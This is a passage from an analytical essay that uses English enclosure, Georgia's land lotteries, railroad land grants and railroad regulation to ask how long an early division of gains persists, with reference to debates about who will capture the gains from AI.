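The 7 percent figure depends heavily on the assumption about population, which in this version would have been 66 percent smaller without railroads. If the population had stayed the same, the productivity loss would have been only 5.5 percent, or about $660 million. If the gain from land is the same, the railroads' share of the total gain rises to about a fifth. But that calculation leaves out workers, whose real wages would have been about a third lower without railroads. Most of the gain still goes to people other than the railroads' owners.

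In 1890 effective regulation was still more than a decade away, so it can't be the main reason the owners collected so little. Competition from other lines and from waterways is a likelier explanation, which suggests that an owner with no competitors might have collected more.

*Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), by the economist William Nordhaus, estimates an even smaller share for innovators in general, about 2.2 percent of the total value of their innovations. The estimate covers American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001 and counts only profits beyond a normal return on investment. Nordhaus compared profits, prices and productivity because, if innovators kept most of the benefit, prices would stay high as costs fell, and profits would rise with productivity.

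The share is small because innovators start with about 7 percent of the benefit and then lose roughly a fifth of their remaining profits each year as competitors catch up. Suppose an invention saves the public £100 million a year. The inventor earns £7 million in the first year and less than £1 million a year after a decade. The inventor's profits over all time total about £35 million, while the public savings continue at £100 million a year.

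### What the averages hide

Owners can become very rich from a small share of a huge gain. In 1890 the railroads earned $285 million, about 2.4 percent of American GDP, and a small group of financiers controlled much of the industry. Huang and Manning worry about owners' power to shape the rules, which depends on how much money the owners have, regardless of how much everyone else gained.

The return on capital also leaves out some of the fortunes that insiders made. In the 1860s, insiders at the Union Pacific railroad gave inflated contracts to Crédit Mobilier, a construction company they owned. A railroad's books record such profits as costs, which makes its later return look lower.

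A larger problem is that "users" include other owners. Hornbeck and Rotemberg say they do not consider how the gains were distributed across people. Some of the extra value probably became profit for manufacturers. Landowners gained as well. Donaldson and Hornbeck estimate in *Railroads and American Economic Growth* that removing the railroads in 1890 would have cut the value of American farmland by 64 percent. A farmer who owned land near a new line became richer, while a tenant on the same land might have had to pay more rent. So the railroads could collect a small share of the gains while most of the rest went to people who already owned something.

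Nordhaus's 2.2 percent is an average across many innovations, most of them easy to copy sooner or later, so a firm with a lasting monopoly could keep a much larger share. His data also end in 2001, before the large internet platforms became dominant.

Even if users keep most of the gains, prices matter a great deal to them. Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that doubling railroad rates in 1890 would have lowered national productivity by 8.7 percent, about a third of the loss from having no railroads.

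### Where the three views disagree

Huang and Manning, Perez and Kshirsagar disagree on four points that historical evidence can help to settle.

1. **How fast an early division fades if nobody intervenes.** Huang and Manning expect it to grow more unequal. Perez agrees about the boom years, and expects improvement only after a crash and reform. Nordhaus's estimate points the other way, since competition wears down innovators' profits within years.
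2. **What a reversal takes.** Huang and Manning think that owners may be able to block one if governments wait. Perez thinks that a crisis can weaken the owners enough, provided that politicians use it. On Kshirsagar's account, governments may not need to change who owns a network if they can control what its owners charge.
3. **Whether income follows ownership.** Huang and Manning assume that it largely does. Kshirsagar argues that in past infrastructure booms it largely did not. Perez thinks that it depends on the stage, with the gains going to a few people during installation and to many more during deployment.
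4. **Whether AI differs from earlier technologies.** Huang and Manning think it does, because its owners may no longer need many workers. Perez sees AI as a further chapter of the computing revolution, which she expects to follow the familiar sequence. Kshirsagar, despite a hopeful reading of the past, suspects that AI companies will be able to collect gains that railroads and utilities could not.

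## English enclosure: how long the new division of land lasted

Enclosure is the oldest of the four cases, so it offers the longest record of whether an early division of property fades when nobody tries to undo it. Economists have measured the first effects of the enclosure acts carefully, but it is much harder to tell how long those effects lasted, because nobody counted England's landowners properly until the 1870s and later researchers have used different definitions.

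### Open fields and common rights

In a classic open-field village, the farmers' strips lay in three huge fields, and after the harvest people with grazing rights turned their animals out on the stubble. On the meadows, pasture and rough ground beyond, villagers could graze livestock, cut turf and gorse, and dig stone, clay and sand. Some of these rights legally belonged to a particular farm or cottage, while others were customary, and families had used them for generations without a document to prove them.

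Few parishes were still organized this simply by the eighteenth century. Heldring and colleagues describe Elmstone Hardwicke in Gloucestershire, where by 1838 the owner of Manor Farm had enclosed 72 percent of the farm and still held the rest as strips and claims on the commons.

Landowners could always enclose land piecemeal, but enclosing a whole parish by agreement required every owner's consent. Parishes with one or two owners therefore tended to enclose early, while those with many small owners stayed open. This requirement kept the old arrangement in place for centuries, until Parliament offered landowners a different rule.

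### The parliamentary procedure

Landowners who wanted an enclosure act hired a lawyer to draft a bill and fixed a notice to the church door on three summer Sundays. They also sent Parliament a list of all the owners, showing the value of each holding and whether its owner agreed, objected or was neutral.

By convention, enclosing a parish usually required the consent of owners holding three-quarters of the land by value. Parliament set no official figure until 1836, when it chose two-thirds, and in earlier decades people sometimes gave the requirement as four-fifths. Most importantly, owners' consent counted in proportion to the value of their land. The average parish in the records of the 1830s had 41 landowners. If four of them held three-quarters of the value, they could enclose the parish against the wishes of the other 37.

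A committee of MPs, mostly from the surrounding area, then checked the bill against Parliament's rules. Opponents could petition against it, and about a fifth of bills failed. But fewer than one person in ten could vote in parliamentary elections, and only one side stood in about 85 percent of contests, so villagers had little influence over the MPs who decided.

If the bill passed, commissioners, usually three, heard everyone's claims and redivided the land. In Kingston Deverill, Wiltshire, this took from June 1782 to August 1785.

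### Who received land and who did not

People who could prove a legal right generally received land in exchange. Tithe owners, who had been entitled to a tenth of what the parish produced, were among the best treated. About 2,200 acts replaced tithes, and under roughly 1,500 of them the tithe owners received only land as payment. In Barton-upon-Humber in Lincolnshire, one couple received land for their tithes, and after enclosure they and two other large landowners together held 63 percent of the parish.

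People who had used the commons only by custom usually got no compensation. Tenants often lost out too, because compensation for a cottage's grazing right went to the cottage's owner.

Small owners received land but had to pay for enclosure, including surveys, fences and new roads. The average cost was at least £12 an acre, so the owner of 20 acres might have owed £240, almost five times what such a farm earned in a year. Payment was due at the time of enclosure, and an owner who could not borrow might have had to sell.

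Karl Marx called the enclosure acts robbery. Most historians now think the commissioners were honest and followed the law closely. But the law favoured people who had documents and cash.

*Commoners* (1993), J. M. Neeson's study of Northamptonshire, traces individual small owners by name through the tax lists. Many of the original families sold up or lost land around the time of enclosure, more than in villages that stayed open. Newcomers took their places on the lists, so the number of small owners often stayed about the same. Earlier historians had relied on those totals and concluded that small owners had survived enclosure.

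### The first effects on harvests and inequality

Simply comparing parishes that had an enclosure act with those that did not is misleading, because many parishes without an act had already enclosed much of their land in other ways. Heldring and colleagues therefore needed a factor that made an act more likely without otherwise affecting farming.

The economists made use of the discretion that MPs had on committees, which meant that bills from some areas passed more easily than bills from others. For each parish, they calculated the share of petitions from the 350 nearest parishes that had succeeded. A parish whose neighbours usually succeeded was more likely to get an act itself. This success rate was unrelated to how rich the parish had been in 1525 or how well its soil suited wheat, so it is a reasonable stand-in for luck.

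Enclosure by act of Parliament raised wheat yields by an estimated 45 percent and the Gini coefficient of land value, a measure of inequality, by 22 points. Both estimates rely on surveys made around 1836. The inequality estimate covers 4,446 parishes, about 800 more than the wheat estimate.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person in a very large group has everything. In a village where some households share all the land equally and the rest have none, the Gini is the share of households with none. It is 0.7 if three households in ten share the land, and 0.9 if one in ten does.

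The average Gini was 0.71 in parishes without an act and 0.78 in parishes with one, a gap of only 7 points. The 22-point estimate is larger because it describes parishes where a friendlier committee could have determined whether an act passed. Places that had little left to enclose, and would never have petitioned, barely affect it. The parishes it describes probably began with more small owners, since villages with few owners had often enclosed already.

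The effect across all parishes is probably much smaller. For wheat, Heldring and colleagues estimate that it is 75 to 78 percent smaller, which would leave a gain of roughly a tenth. Their main results don't include a similar estimate for inequality, but the 22-point increase in the Gini should not be applied to England as a whole.

The estimates are also imprecise. The likely range for the effect on the Gini is about 2 to 42 points, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its exact size. The wheat result holds when the economists leave the nearest 100 or so parishes out of the success rate, but it shrinks to nothing when they leave out many more. This may be because distant parishes provide little information about a local committee, or because something else that neighbouring parishes shared explains part of the result.

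These results don't show how long the inequality lasted. The surveys cover only one point in time, around 1836, and include both parishes that had enclosed five years earlier and parishes that had enclosed in the 1750s. An effect that faded quickly and one that grew for decades could produce the same average.

The study follows only one outcome over time, the rent on land belonging to charities. Rents rose by about a quarter in the decade of enclosure and were still about 18 percent higher three decades later. By the fourth decade, the estimate was about 9 percent and too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Heldring and colleagues suggest that the estimate fell because other landowners eventually enclosed the comparison plots too. These results give some indication of how long enclosed land kept its advantage in rent, but they don't show who owned it.

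### The villages were already unequal

Land in open-field villages was already very unequally divided before the enclosure acts. In parishes that still had commons, typically 40 to 50 percent of men owned no land, and the Gini coefficient for land ownership, counting those men, was between 0.65 and 0.82.

In an open village, a labourer with no land might still keep a cow on the common or heat a cottage with turf from it. The Gini of land value misses the loss of these uses altogether, because it counts that labourer's land as zero both before and after enclosure. The surveys of the 1830s also left out anyone who neither owned nor rented land.

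For the poorest villagers, the largest change may have been in access to land, which the land figures don't measure well. Some villagers left, and in the 1851 census, parishes with an enclosure act were more likely than others to have sent a large share of their migrants to the industrial north. Those migrants were no more likely than others to work in manufacturing.

### Landowners in 1873

The 1861 census recorded only 30,766 landowners, and radicals used the number to attack the landed class. Hyder's *The Case for Land Nationalisation* explains that this dispute led to an official inquiry, the Return of Owners of Land. Officials compiled it in 1873, and the government published it in 1875. They found 921,316 owners in England and about 973,000 in England and Wales.

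The two counts differ thirtyfold because the census counted people who gave landowning as their occupation, whereas the officials counted anyone with a plot, including a shopkeeper who owned a house and garden. Almost three-quarters of the owners the officials counted had less than an acre.

The new total of landowners seemed to refute the radicals only until people looked at the acreage. John Bateman, a landowner, corrected the lists, which counted a duke with estates in five counties five times. He calculated that about 4,200 peers, great landowners and squires held 54 percent of England and Wales.

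The historian Michael Turner estimated that enclosure acts covered about a fifth of England. Even if all of that land had gone to great estates, more than half of their land would have come from other sources, such as older enclosures, purchases and marriages. Families also kept estates together through strict settlements, legal arrangements that let each heir receive the income but not sell the land.

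The Return also can't show whether the gap that Heldring and colleagues found in 1836 was still there in 1873, because officials listed owners by county and a researcher cannot easily tell which parish an estate was in. It does show that land ownership was extremely concentrated half a century after the peak of enclosure.

### The great land sales

Parliament loosened the settlements in 1882 and 1890 so that the heads of landed families could sell. Large sales began around 1910 and surged after the First World War. In 1921 the Estates Gazette, a property trade paper, announced that a quarter of the land in England and Wales had changed hands in four years. The historian F. M. L. Thompson made the figure famous. Many historians have described the sales as the largest transfer of English land since Henry VIII dissolved the monasteries.

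The figures behind the claim don't fit together well. *England Changing Hands* (2016) equates a quarter with 6 to 8 million acres between 1918 and 1921. That is 16 to 22 percent of the roughly 37 million acres in England and Wales, and about a quarter only of the 27 million or so acres of farmland. Rothery, in *The wealth of the English landed gentry, 1870–1935*, gives around 6 million acres as the generally accepted figure, but for 1910 to 1921, a period three times as long.

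Official records can't settle how long the new division of land lasted. When an MP asked for figures on farmland sales in 1907, the government had none and recommended the Estates Gazette's yearbook of auctions (Hansard, 1907). Ministers still had no figures two decades later (Hansard, 1928). Auction reports miss private sales and may count a farm twice if a speculator bought an estate and resold it in pieces.

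According to a review in Reviews in History, the historians John Beckett and Michael Turner re-examined the evidence and concluded that the sales were less important than others had claimed. Thompson published a reply defending the original account.

Farm statistics suggest that farmers in England and Wales owned about 11 percent of the farmland they worked in 1914 and about 36 percent in 1927. That shift of nearly 7 million acres makes the size of the transfer believable, but the figures span 13 years, so they are only a partial check. In *The agricultural output of England and Wales 1925*, government statisticians called the changes in ownership since the war "abnormally great".

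Most of the buyers were the farmers who already rented the land, so the sales changed the structure of ownership as well as the owners. They came about a century after most of the enclosure acts. But they didn't restore anything to the descendants of the commoners, since labourers could rarely afford a farm. Small farms also kept disappearing. Jones, in a doctoral thesis on interwar farming, found that they disappeared at a disproportionately high rate compared with large ones.

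### Why the landowners sold, and what they kept

Reformers spent decades trying to break up the great estates. *Michael Thompson* (Daunton, 2020), a memoir of the historian, reports his argument that legal obstacles to selling mattered less than reformers believed. He thought owners kept their land largely for the influence it gave them, so lower legal fees would not persuade them to sell.

By 1910 landowners were getting less from their land. Farm prices had fallen since the 1870s, more men could vote, and David Lloyd George, the most prominent Liberal reformer, was campaigning against landlords. Thompson later suggested that by selling, landowners had made themselves "moving targets" for reformers. On this reading, political pressure helped cause the sales, even though the outbreak of war ended Lloyd George's plan for a Ministry of Land.

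Selling land did not necessarily make a family poorer. Rothery studied 250 landowners from 124 gentry families in Devon, Hertfordshire and Lincolnshire who died between 1870 and 1935. They left over £19 million in personal wealth, an average of about £78,000 each, and the totals held up through the decades when farming was struggling and land was being sold. Families had moved money into safer investments, in some cases well before the war.

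The sample leans towards the richer gentry. Prices also roughly doubled during the war, so a fortune of the same size in pounds bought much less in 1920 than in 1913. Even so, Rothery's work suggests that selling an asset does not necessarily end a fortune, since the sellers kept much of their wealth in another form after the land passed to farmers.

### Comparing the old counts with modern ones

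One modern estimate comes from 1970s research by Doreen Massey and Alejandrina Catalano. The New Statesman cites it and remarks on how little British landownership has changed. Another comes from *Who Owns England?* (2019), for which the campaigner Guy Shrubsole pieced together company records, maps and official data.

| Count | Area | Result | Problem for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census, 1861 | England and Wales | 30,766 owners | Counts only those who gave landowning as an occupation |
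| Return, 1873 | England and Wales, without London | About 973,000 owners | Lists some people several times and treats very long leases as ownership |
| Bateman's correction | England and Wales | About 4,200 owners with 54 percent of the land | Covers peers and people with at least 1,000 acres, and leaves out institutions |
| Massey and Catalano, mid-1970s | Britain | Private individuals own about 60 percent | Gives the type of owner, not how many owners there are |
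| Shrubsole, 2019 | England | About 25,000 owners with half the land | Includes companies, and the owners of about 17 percent of the land are unknown |

Only Bateman's and Shrubsole's figures describe concentration in roughly the same way. If they were fully comparable, the group that owned about half the land would have grown from one person in 5,400 to one in 2,200. The group would still be tiny. However, Shrubsole's group includes companies, which may have thousands of shareholders or just one.

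Shrubsole also estimates that the aristocracy and gentry own about 30 percent of England. The half-life formula gives a half-life of about 170 years for the fall from Bateman's 54 percent over 146 years. I would not put much weight on this figure, because the categories differ and the decline was far from steady. Much of it seems to have come in the two decades after 1910. The figure is also not a half-life for enclosure, since most of the land in the great estates had never been subject to an enclosure act.

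### Saving the remaining commons

Some commons survived, and from the 1860s people organised to keep them. The Commons Preservation Society began in 1865. In 1866 Parliament stopped further enclosure around London. That year a commoner named Augustus Smith sent a trainload of labourers to Berkhamsted Common in Hertfordshire to pull down Lord Brownlow's fences, and the courts later sided with Smith. In 1874 a judge ruled that landowners had illegally enclosed much of Epping Forest, and four years later Parliament placed the forest in the care of the City of London.

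These campaigns worked mainly because the common rights still existed. Smith had grazing rights to defend, and the City of London brought the Epping case as the owner of land with rights in the forest. Once commissioners had completed an enclosure under an act, the old rights were gone and nobody had grounds to sue. For each parish, the act therefore roughly marked the end of the period when people could challenge the division of land. In 1870, people with common rights could still defend an open common in court, but restoring one enclosed in 1790 required buying the land or persuading Parliament to take it.

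Daunton recounts how Thomas Maryon Wilson's will of 1821 prevented the heir from granting leases long enough for housebuilding at Hampstead Heath in London. The restriction was meant to protect the family's property, but it also kept public purchase possible for more than sixty years and gave preservationists time to campaign. In the late 1880s London's public works board bought land and added it to the heath.

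Later laws changed access without changing ownership. The public gained a right to walk on urban commons in 1925. An act of 1949 let local authorities negotiate access to open country, and the Countryside and Rights of Way Act of 2000 created a right to walk over mountain, moor, heath, down and registered common, which together cover about 8 percent of England. These laws restored walking access up to 250 years after enclosure had ended it, but they did not restore the right to graze a cow or cut fuel.

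### Ireland's transfer of land to tenants

Government intervention went much further in Ireland. In 1870 most Irish farmland belonged to landlords, many of whose titles went back to the confiscations of the seventeenth century, and only about 3 percent of farmers owned their farms. By 1929 about 97 percent did.

The change began with the Land War of 1879 to 1882, when tenants organised to withhold rent and shun people who took over the farms of evicted neighbours. Parliament responded in 1881 by letting tribunals set fair rents, which made being a landlord less profitable. From 1885 it lent tenants the full price of their farms. The Wyndham Act of 1903 improved the terms for both landlords and tenants, and the new Irish state made the remaining sales compulsory in 1923.

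Suppose a tenant paid £20 a year in rent and agreed to buy the farm for £400. Under the 1903 act, the tenant repaid the state 3.25 percent a year, or £13, for 68½ years and then owned the farm. The landlord received £448, which was the price plus a 12 percent bonus. Invested at 3.5 percent, that brought in about £16 a year with no rent to collect. The tenant paid £7 a year less than before, while the landlord's income fell by only about £4. This was possible because the state could borrow at a much lower rate than a farmer and paid the bonus itself.

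This was a true reversal, but it came some two centuries after the arrangement it undid, and it was expensive and incomplete. Landlords were compensated, most labourers without a tenancy gained no farm, and Britain and Ireland fought a trade war over the repayments in the 1930s.

The same Parliament passed the Irish acts but left English estates largely alone. English landlords had fewer enemies among their tenants, and England had no Land War. Age cannot explain the difference, since both arrangements were old by 1880. Irish tenants were organised and had a specific claim to the land they farmed, whereas the descendants of English commoners had scattered, many of them to towns, and had no claim that a court would recognise.

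## How fast a first division of land fades: evidence from the American frontier

Economists can't tell from English records how quickly the effects of enclosure faded, but they can measure the effects of a first division of land much more cleanly on the American frontier. Governments there handed out large areas by lottery or in a fixed pattern that took little account of which plots were good, and census takers and tax assessors recorded the farms for more than a century afterwards. Economists can therefore compare neighbouring places that differed mainly in how the land was first divided. These were first divisions only among settlers. The land that Georgia gave away had belonged to the Creek and the Cherokee, whom the authorities evicted.

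Land lacks some of the things that might make an early lead in technology last. A farm doesn't become more useful because other people have similar ones, and its owner can't use it to shut rivals out of a national market. The lessons that carry over to technology are how long ordinary buying and selling takes to correct a poor first allocation, and what hinders that correction.

### Georgia's land lotteries

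Georgia gave away almost three-quarters of its territory in eight lotteries in the first third of the nineteenth century. It chose lotteries because of scandals in the 1790s, when land companies bribed a majority of the state legislature. Surveyors divided the land into a grid. Officials then drew names from one barrel and, for each name, a slip from a second barrel, which held the parcels and enough blanks to match the number of names. Winners could sell their land at once without ever visiting it.

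Parcels were the same size within each wave of the lotteries, but the size varied between waves. It was 40 acres where officials expected to find gold and 490 acres around the swamps of the south-east. Bleakley and Ferrie measured how long these parcel sizes affected farm sizes. The lotteries chose winners at random, but officials set larger parcels where they thought the land was poor. If poor land needs large farms, farms there would have been large in 1900 whatever parcel size officials had chosen.

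To deal with this, the two economists used counties up to 200 kilometres outside the lottery area, where settlers had mostly claimed or bought land gradually. They assigned each outside county the parcel size of the nearest lottery land. If soil and climate explained the link between parcel size and farm size, the link should have appeared on both sides of the border. Any extra link inside the lottery area was probably caused by the grid.

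The effect is the number of extra acres in the average later farm for each extra acre in the original parcel. Suppose one district had 250-acre parcels and another had 490-acre parcels, a gap of 240 acres. An effect of 1 means that farms in the second district were later 240 acres larger on average, after accounting for differences in the land itself. An effect of 0.5 means they were 120 acres larger, and an effect of 0.1 means 24.

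In 1850 the effect was about 1. In 1880, 50 to 80 years after the lotteries, it was still about 1. It fell to about 0.5 by 1900 and 0.1 by 1930, and Bleakley and Ferrie conclude that it disappeared after 150 years.

Tax records show the same pattern in one small district of Thomas County, where the boundary between two lottery waves ran through the district. Thirty-four years after the lottery, about four in ten parcels on each side were still exactly their original size, 490 acres on one side and 250 on the other.

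The estimates from before the Civil War are less certain. When Bleakley and Ferrie use only counties within 100 kilometres of the border, the effect in 1860 loses statistical significance, although comparisons within Georgia give a clear result for that year. The census also defined a farm by who worked it, so after the war a landlord's estate could count as many small tenant farms. The figures are therefore a better measure of how people farmed the land than of who owned it.

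The owners changed much faster than the parcel sizes, which stayed as the surveyors had set them for decades. The historian David Weiman examined tax records from four counties that Georgia had opened by lottery in the 1820s and found that only 12 percent of the landowners had won the parcel they occupied. In 1850, 18 years after the last lottery, winners were only two percentage points more likely than losers to live in the area where the prizes were. Most of the first holders had sold their land or never moved there.

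### Why trade took so long to correct the farms

An economist might have expected farmers to correct the sizes quickly. According to the Coase theorem, people who have clear property rights and can bargain at no cost will trade until each resource is in its most valuable use, whoever owned it at the start.

The theorem comes from *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase 1960), which uses the example of a rancher whose cattle trample a neighbour's crops. Suppose a third steer would destroy $3 worth of crops. If the rancher is liable, keeping the steer costs the rancher an extra $3. If the rancher is not liable, the farmer will offer up to $3 for the rancher to do without the steer, so keeping it means giving up $3. Either way, the rancher keeps the steer only if it brings in enough to cover that $3 as well as its other costs, so the law affects who pays whom but not the size of the herd.

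The theorem is therefore about efficiency, not fairness. Coase noted that a bargain could leave the use of resources unchanged and "merely alter the distribution of income and wealth". Farmers could in principle trade land until every farm was the ideal size, while people who received no land at the start still had none.

Coase also stressed that real bargaining is costly, as it was in Georgia. A farmer usually needs land next to the farm, so there are few possible sellers. If three neighbouring farms would do better as one, the last owner to sell can hold out for most of the gain.

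Small errors in farm size are hard to correct by trading land, even when everyone is reasonable. Suppose the best size for a farm is 200 acres, two neighbours have 190 each, and the loss from being too small grows with the square of the shortfall, so that a farm ten acres short loses $100 a year and one 20 acres short loses $400. If one farmer buys ten acres from the other, the buyer gains $100 a year and the seller loses another $300, so no price suits both. Twenty such farms could become 19 farms of the right size, but one farmer would have to sell the whole farm and the other 19 would have to redraw their boundaries together.

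Some owners were also impossible to find. Farmers in this period often abandoned their land after a bad year and moved west, but they remained its legal owners for some time.

Farmers just outside the lottery area could expand more easily because much of the land there had no private owner yet. In the parts of Alabama and Florida within 20 miles of the lottery land, buyers had acquired at most two-fifths of the land they would eventually buy after 20 years, so a farmer who needed more could often get the empty plot next door. In Georgia, almost every neighbouring plot had an owner from the first day. Alabama and Florida also used a rectangular grid, and the results change little when Bleakley and Ferrie leave out either state. They conclude that farm sizes were rigid because all the land was given out at once, not because of the grid. Their conclusion is persuasive, though it rests on a lottery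 in only one state.

To estimate the cost, they assumed that farms outside the lottery area were about the right size, measured how far Georgia's farms were from that size, and checked whether land was worth less where the gap was larger. They estimate that the wrong sizes lowered land values in the lottery counties by about 20 percent in 1880 and by a few percent in 1920. Alternative versions of the estimate give losses of 11 to 22 percent for the late nineteenth century.

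### The railroad checkerboard

The second set of measurements comes from land that Congress divided like a chessboard. *The legacy of public land grant-making in patterns*, by the former government lawyer John Leshy, traces the pattern to an 1827 grant that helped Indiana build a canal. Congress gave away alternate squares and kept the rest, hoping to sell them for more once the canal had raised their value. Grants to transcontinental railroads, which began in 1862, spread the pattern across the West and eventually exceeded 100 million acres. Railroads received about 16 percent of Nebraska, including every other square mile along the two main lines, according to Nebraska Studies' *Land Grants and the Decline of the Railroads*.

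Ownership became concentrated because neighbouring squares had different rules, not because of the checkerboard pattern itself. Families could claim small homesteads on many of the government's squares, while some buyers of railroad land acquired thousands of acres. Soil and distance from the railway were much the same on both kinds of square, so the checkerboard is a good test of the effects of large holdings.

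Smith used a large database of property assessments to compare land by how concentrated its ownership once was. Land where ownership was more concentrated is worth 4.5 percent less today and has 23 percent less fixed capital, such as buildings and irrigation. Its owners were less likely to improve it for crops and more likely to leave it as grazing land (Peretti 2026, *UMD Economist Shows How American Frontier Policy Still Shapes Socioeconomics Today*).

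Smith attributes much of this to tenants who paid their rent as a share of the crop. Suppose clearing stones from a field takes $100 worth of work and adds $150 to the harvest. A farmer who owns the field gains $50, but a tenant who owes half the crop gets only $75 and loses $25, so the tenant doesn't clear the stones.

Large holdings should be easier to correct than small ones, because an owner can split a large farm without persuading any neighbours. Yet some effects of the large holdings remain, which suggests that the difficulty of merging farms was only one reason trade was slow to correct the first division.

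Smith told the University of Maryland that later land reform takes a huge amount of political capital, so the best policy may have been "to ensure an equal distribution from the beginning". This argument depends partly on markets having corrected the division slowly, which the measured effects support. The checkerboard study compares plots of land, not attempts at reform, so the claim that reform would have been much harder later rests on experience elsewhere.

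People also kept fighting over access long after the land had changed hands. In the late nineteenth century, wealthy investors bought railroad squares and fenced the outside of the checkerboard, which gave them control of the public squares in between. Congress banned this in 1885, but enforcement was slow. More recently, a Wyoming landowner sued hunters for nearly $8 million because they stepped from one public square to another across the corner of private land. A federal appeals court sided with the hunters in 2025.

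A checkerboard of land in Palm Springs, California, changed much faster once the government loosened restrictions on the tribal squares. In the 1870s the government gave alternate squares to the Southern Pacific Railroad and the Agua Caliente tribe. The tribe's members could not easily sell or mortgage their land, and until the mid-1950s they could lease it for only five years, so hardly anyone wanted to build a good house on it. In *Checkerboards and Coase*, Akee (2006) reports that the typical home on tribal land was worth about $5,000 in 1960, compared with $26,300 on the neighbouring squares.

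The government raised the maximum lease to 65 years in 1959. Over the next four decades, the two kinds of square converged in the number and value of their homes. Most of the tribal land stayed in the same ownership, but the terms on which other people could use it changed. The gap, which had lasted some 80 years, was therefore mostly the effect of a rule that Congress could change with a single law.

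### Steady fading and a long plateau

Smith finds that 23 to 64 percent of the effects of early land concentration remain. If these effects faded at a constant percentage rate over 150 years, their half-lives are between about 71 and 233 years.

Even this wide range depends on the starting date. Peretti compares the modern gaps with those of the early 1900s. If Smith's historical measurements also date from then, only about 110 years have passed, and the half-lives fall to about 52 and 171 years. These figures are for the effects of concentrated ownership on land values and investment, and the concentration itself may have faded faster or more slowly.

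The effect in Georgia did not fade steadily. Measurements at only two dates couldn't have shown this, but Georgia has a census figure for almost every decade. The table counts years from 1820, roughly the middle of the lotteries, and compares the measured effect with a steady decline that has a half-life of 33 years and reaches the same level in 1930.

| Year | Measured effect of parcel size | Effect if it had faded steadily |
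|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 1 (by definition) | 1 |
| 1850 | About 1 | 0.53 |
| 1880 | About 1 | 0.28 |
| 1900 | About 0.5 | 0.19 |
| 1930 | About 0.1 | 0.1 |

Assuming a steady decline would put the effect in 1880 at just over a quarter of its original size, when in fact almost all of it remained. The market had done almost nothing to correct Georgia's farms since 1850. From 1880 to 1930 the effect halved about every 15 years, which removed nine-tenths of it. The Civil War did not cause a sudden break, so the plateau did not end with one obvious event that people could have seen coming.

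The effect of the first division also faded unevenly across the state. In 1930, farm sizes still changed abruptly at the line between the 40-acre and 160-acre parcels in the north-west, but there was no clear change at the edge of the 490-acre parcels in the south-east.

### The lottery winners' families

The lotteries also let researchers test whether winners' families kept their advantage for as long as the original farm sizes lasted. In the 1832 lottery, officials drew about 85,000 names for some 18,300 parcels of 160 acres, and nearly every eligible white man in Georgia took part. In a follow-up study, *Shocking Behavior* (2015), Bleakley and Ferrie identified about 14,000 of these men in the 1850 census and traced their sons and grandchildren to 1880.

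In 1850 the winners were about $700 richer than the losers, roughly five years' pay for an unskilled labourer. But the winners were no more likely to send their children to school, and their sons were not detectably richer in 1860 or 1870. By 1880 the sons were no more literate and had no better jobs. The grandchildren were no more literate and were slightly less likely to be in school. The advantage was clear after 18 years but could no longer be detected in the records a generation later, when the parcel sizes still had their full effect on farms.

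The wealth data can't firmly rule out a gain of about $140 per son in 1870, which is what each would have had if the winners had simply divided the windfall among their children. The data do rule out a windfall that grew substantially as it passed to the sons. Emancipation wiped out the money some winners had put into buying enslaved people, but that can't explain why the sons were no richer in 1860.

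Family advantage in general did last. Among the same men, fathers with twice as much wealth had sons who were about 9 to 21 percent richer in 1870. Since money won at random did not have this effect, Bleakley and Ferrie infer that families passed on other characteristics that helped their children. The lottery result is much weaker evidence about great fortunes. A winner with an extra $700 could buy a better farm but could hardly change the laws to protect his family's position, which Huang and Manning fear the owners of AI will do.

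The effects of a windfall lasted longer among a much poorer group. Villarreal (2025) studied Creek Freedmen in Oklahoma, Black landholders descended from enslaved people, some of whom became suddenly richer when drillers found oil on their plots. The oil added only modestly to the assets the families held later. But their children were less likely to work, stayed in school longer, and had more education as adults. One plausible reason for the difference from Georgia is that more of these families needed their children's wages. If so, how long a windfall benefits a family depends partly on what the family could not afford before.

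## Railways: what it took to change control and prices

Farmers in Georgia could eventually correct a poor first division of land by trading with each other. Railway customers could not fix high rates this way, because a farmer with only one line nearby had to pay its rates or do without. Changing who owned the railways or what they charged usually took government action. American and British governments have tried to make such changes many times since the 1840s, so the railways are good evidence of how hard an early arrangement becomes to change.

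Who owns a railway, who runs it and what it charges can change separately. In 1918 the US government ran almost every major American railroad and set its rates, while private shareholders still owned the lines.

### Charters and land grants

An American railroad company usually began with a charter from a state legislature, which let it build along a route and buy land there even from unwilling owners. Between 1850 and 1871 Congress also gave railroads roughly 130 million acres of public land, much of it in the checkerboard pattern that Smith studied. Neither the charters nor the land grants gave government much control over prices. According to vLex's *Interstate Commerce Act 24 Stat. 379 (1887)*, the railroads remained "essentially unregulated" until the 1870s.

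At the start, Congress required railroads that received land to carry soldiers and government freight at a discount, usually half the normal rate. The discount lasted until 1946. Ordinary customers had no such guarantee, and no effective limit on their rates until 1906.

### How bankruptcies concentrated control

The Panic of 1873 began when Jay Cooke's bank failed while trying to finance the Northern Pacific railroad. By the usual count, 89 of the country's 364 railroads went bankrupt. After another panic in 1893, court-appointed managers ran about a quarter of the country's track.

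When a railroad went bankrupt, the court's manager usually kept the trains running while bankers renegotiated its debts. For example, a railroad that owed $100 million at 6 percent had to pay $6 million a year in interest. If it earned only $4 million, the bankers might persuade its lenders to accept $75 million of new bonds at 4 percent, which cost $3 million a year, plus shares that paid a dividend only in good years. The bankers then often put the company's voting shares into a trust that let them choose the directors for several years. J. P. Morgan reorganised several railroads this way and discouraged them from competing with each other.

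By 1906, seven groups held about two-thirds of the mileage, controlled 85 percent of railroad earnings and shared many directors, according to *Consolidations*, an online history of the industry. This concentration appeared about 70 years after the first lines opened. Many separate private companies had owned the early railways, so the monopolists people remember were not the original owners. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US communications regulator, expects a bust in AI to help dominant firms absorb their rivals in much the same way (Wheeler 2026, *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*).

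### The first federal law

Farmers objected to railroad prices long before the seven groups formed. Several railroads might compete to carry goods between two big cities, while a small town between them had only one line. A farmer there could pay more to send grain 100 miles than a city merchant paid to send it 300 miles over the same track. Large shippers also negotiated secret refunds, called rebates.

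In the 1870s farmers in the Granger movement persuaded several states, mostly in the Midwest, to limit rates. The Supreme Court allowed this in 1877, but in 1886 it ruled that states could not regulate journeys that crossed state lines, which included most long-distance freight. Congress had not yet regulated this freight either, although according to vLex its members had worked on more than 150 bills over nearly 20 years.

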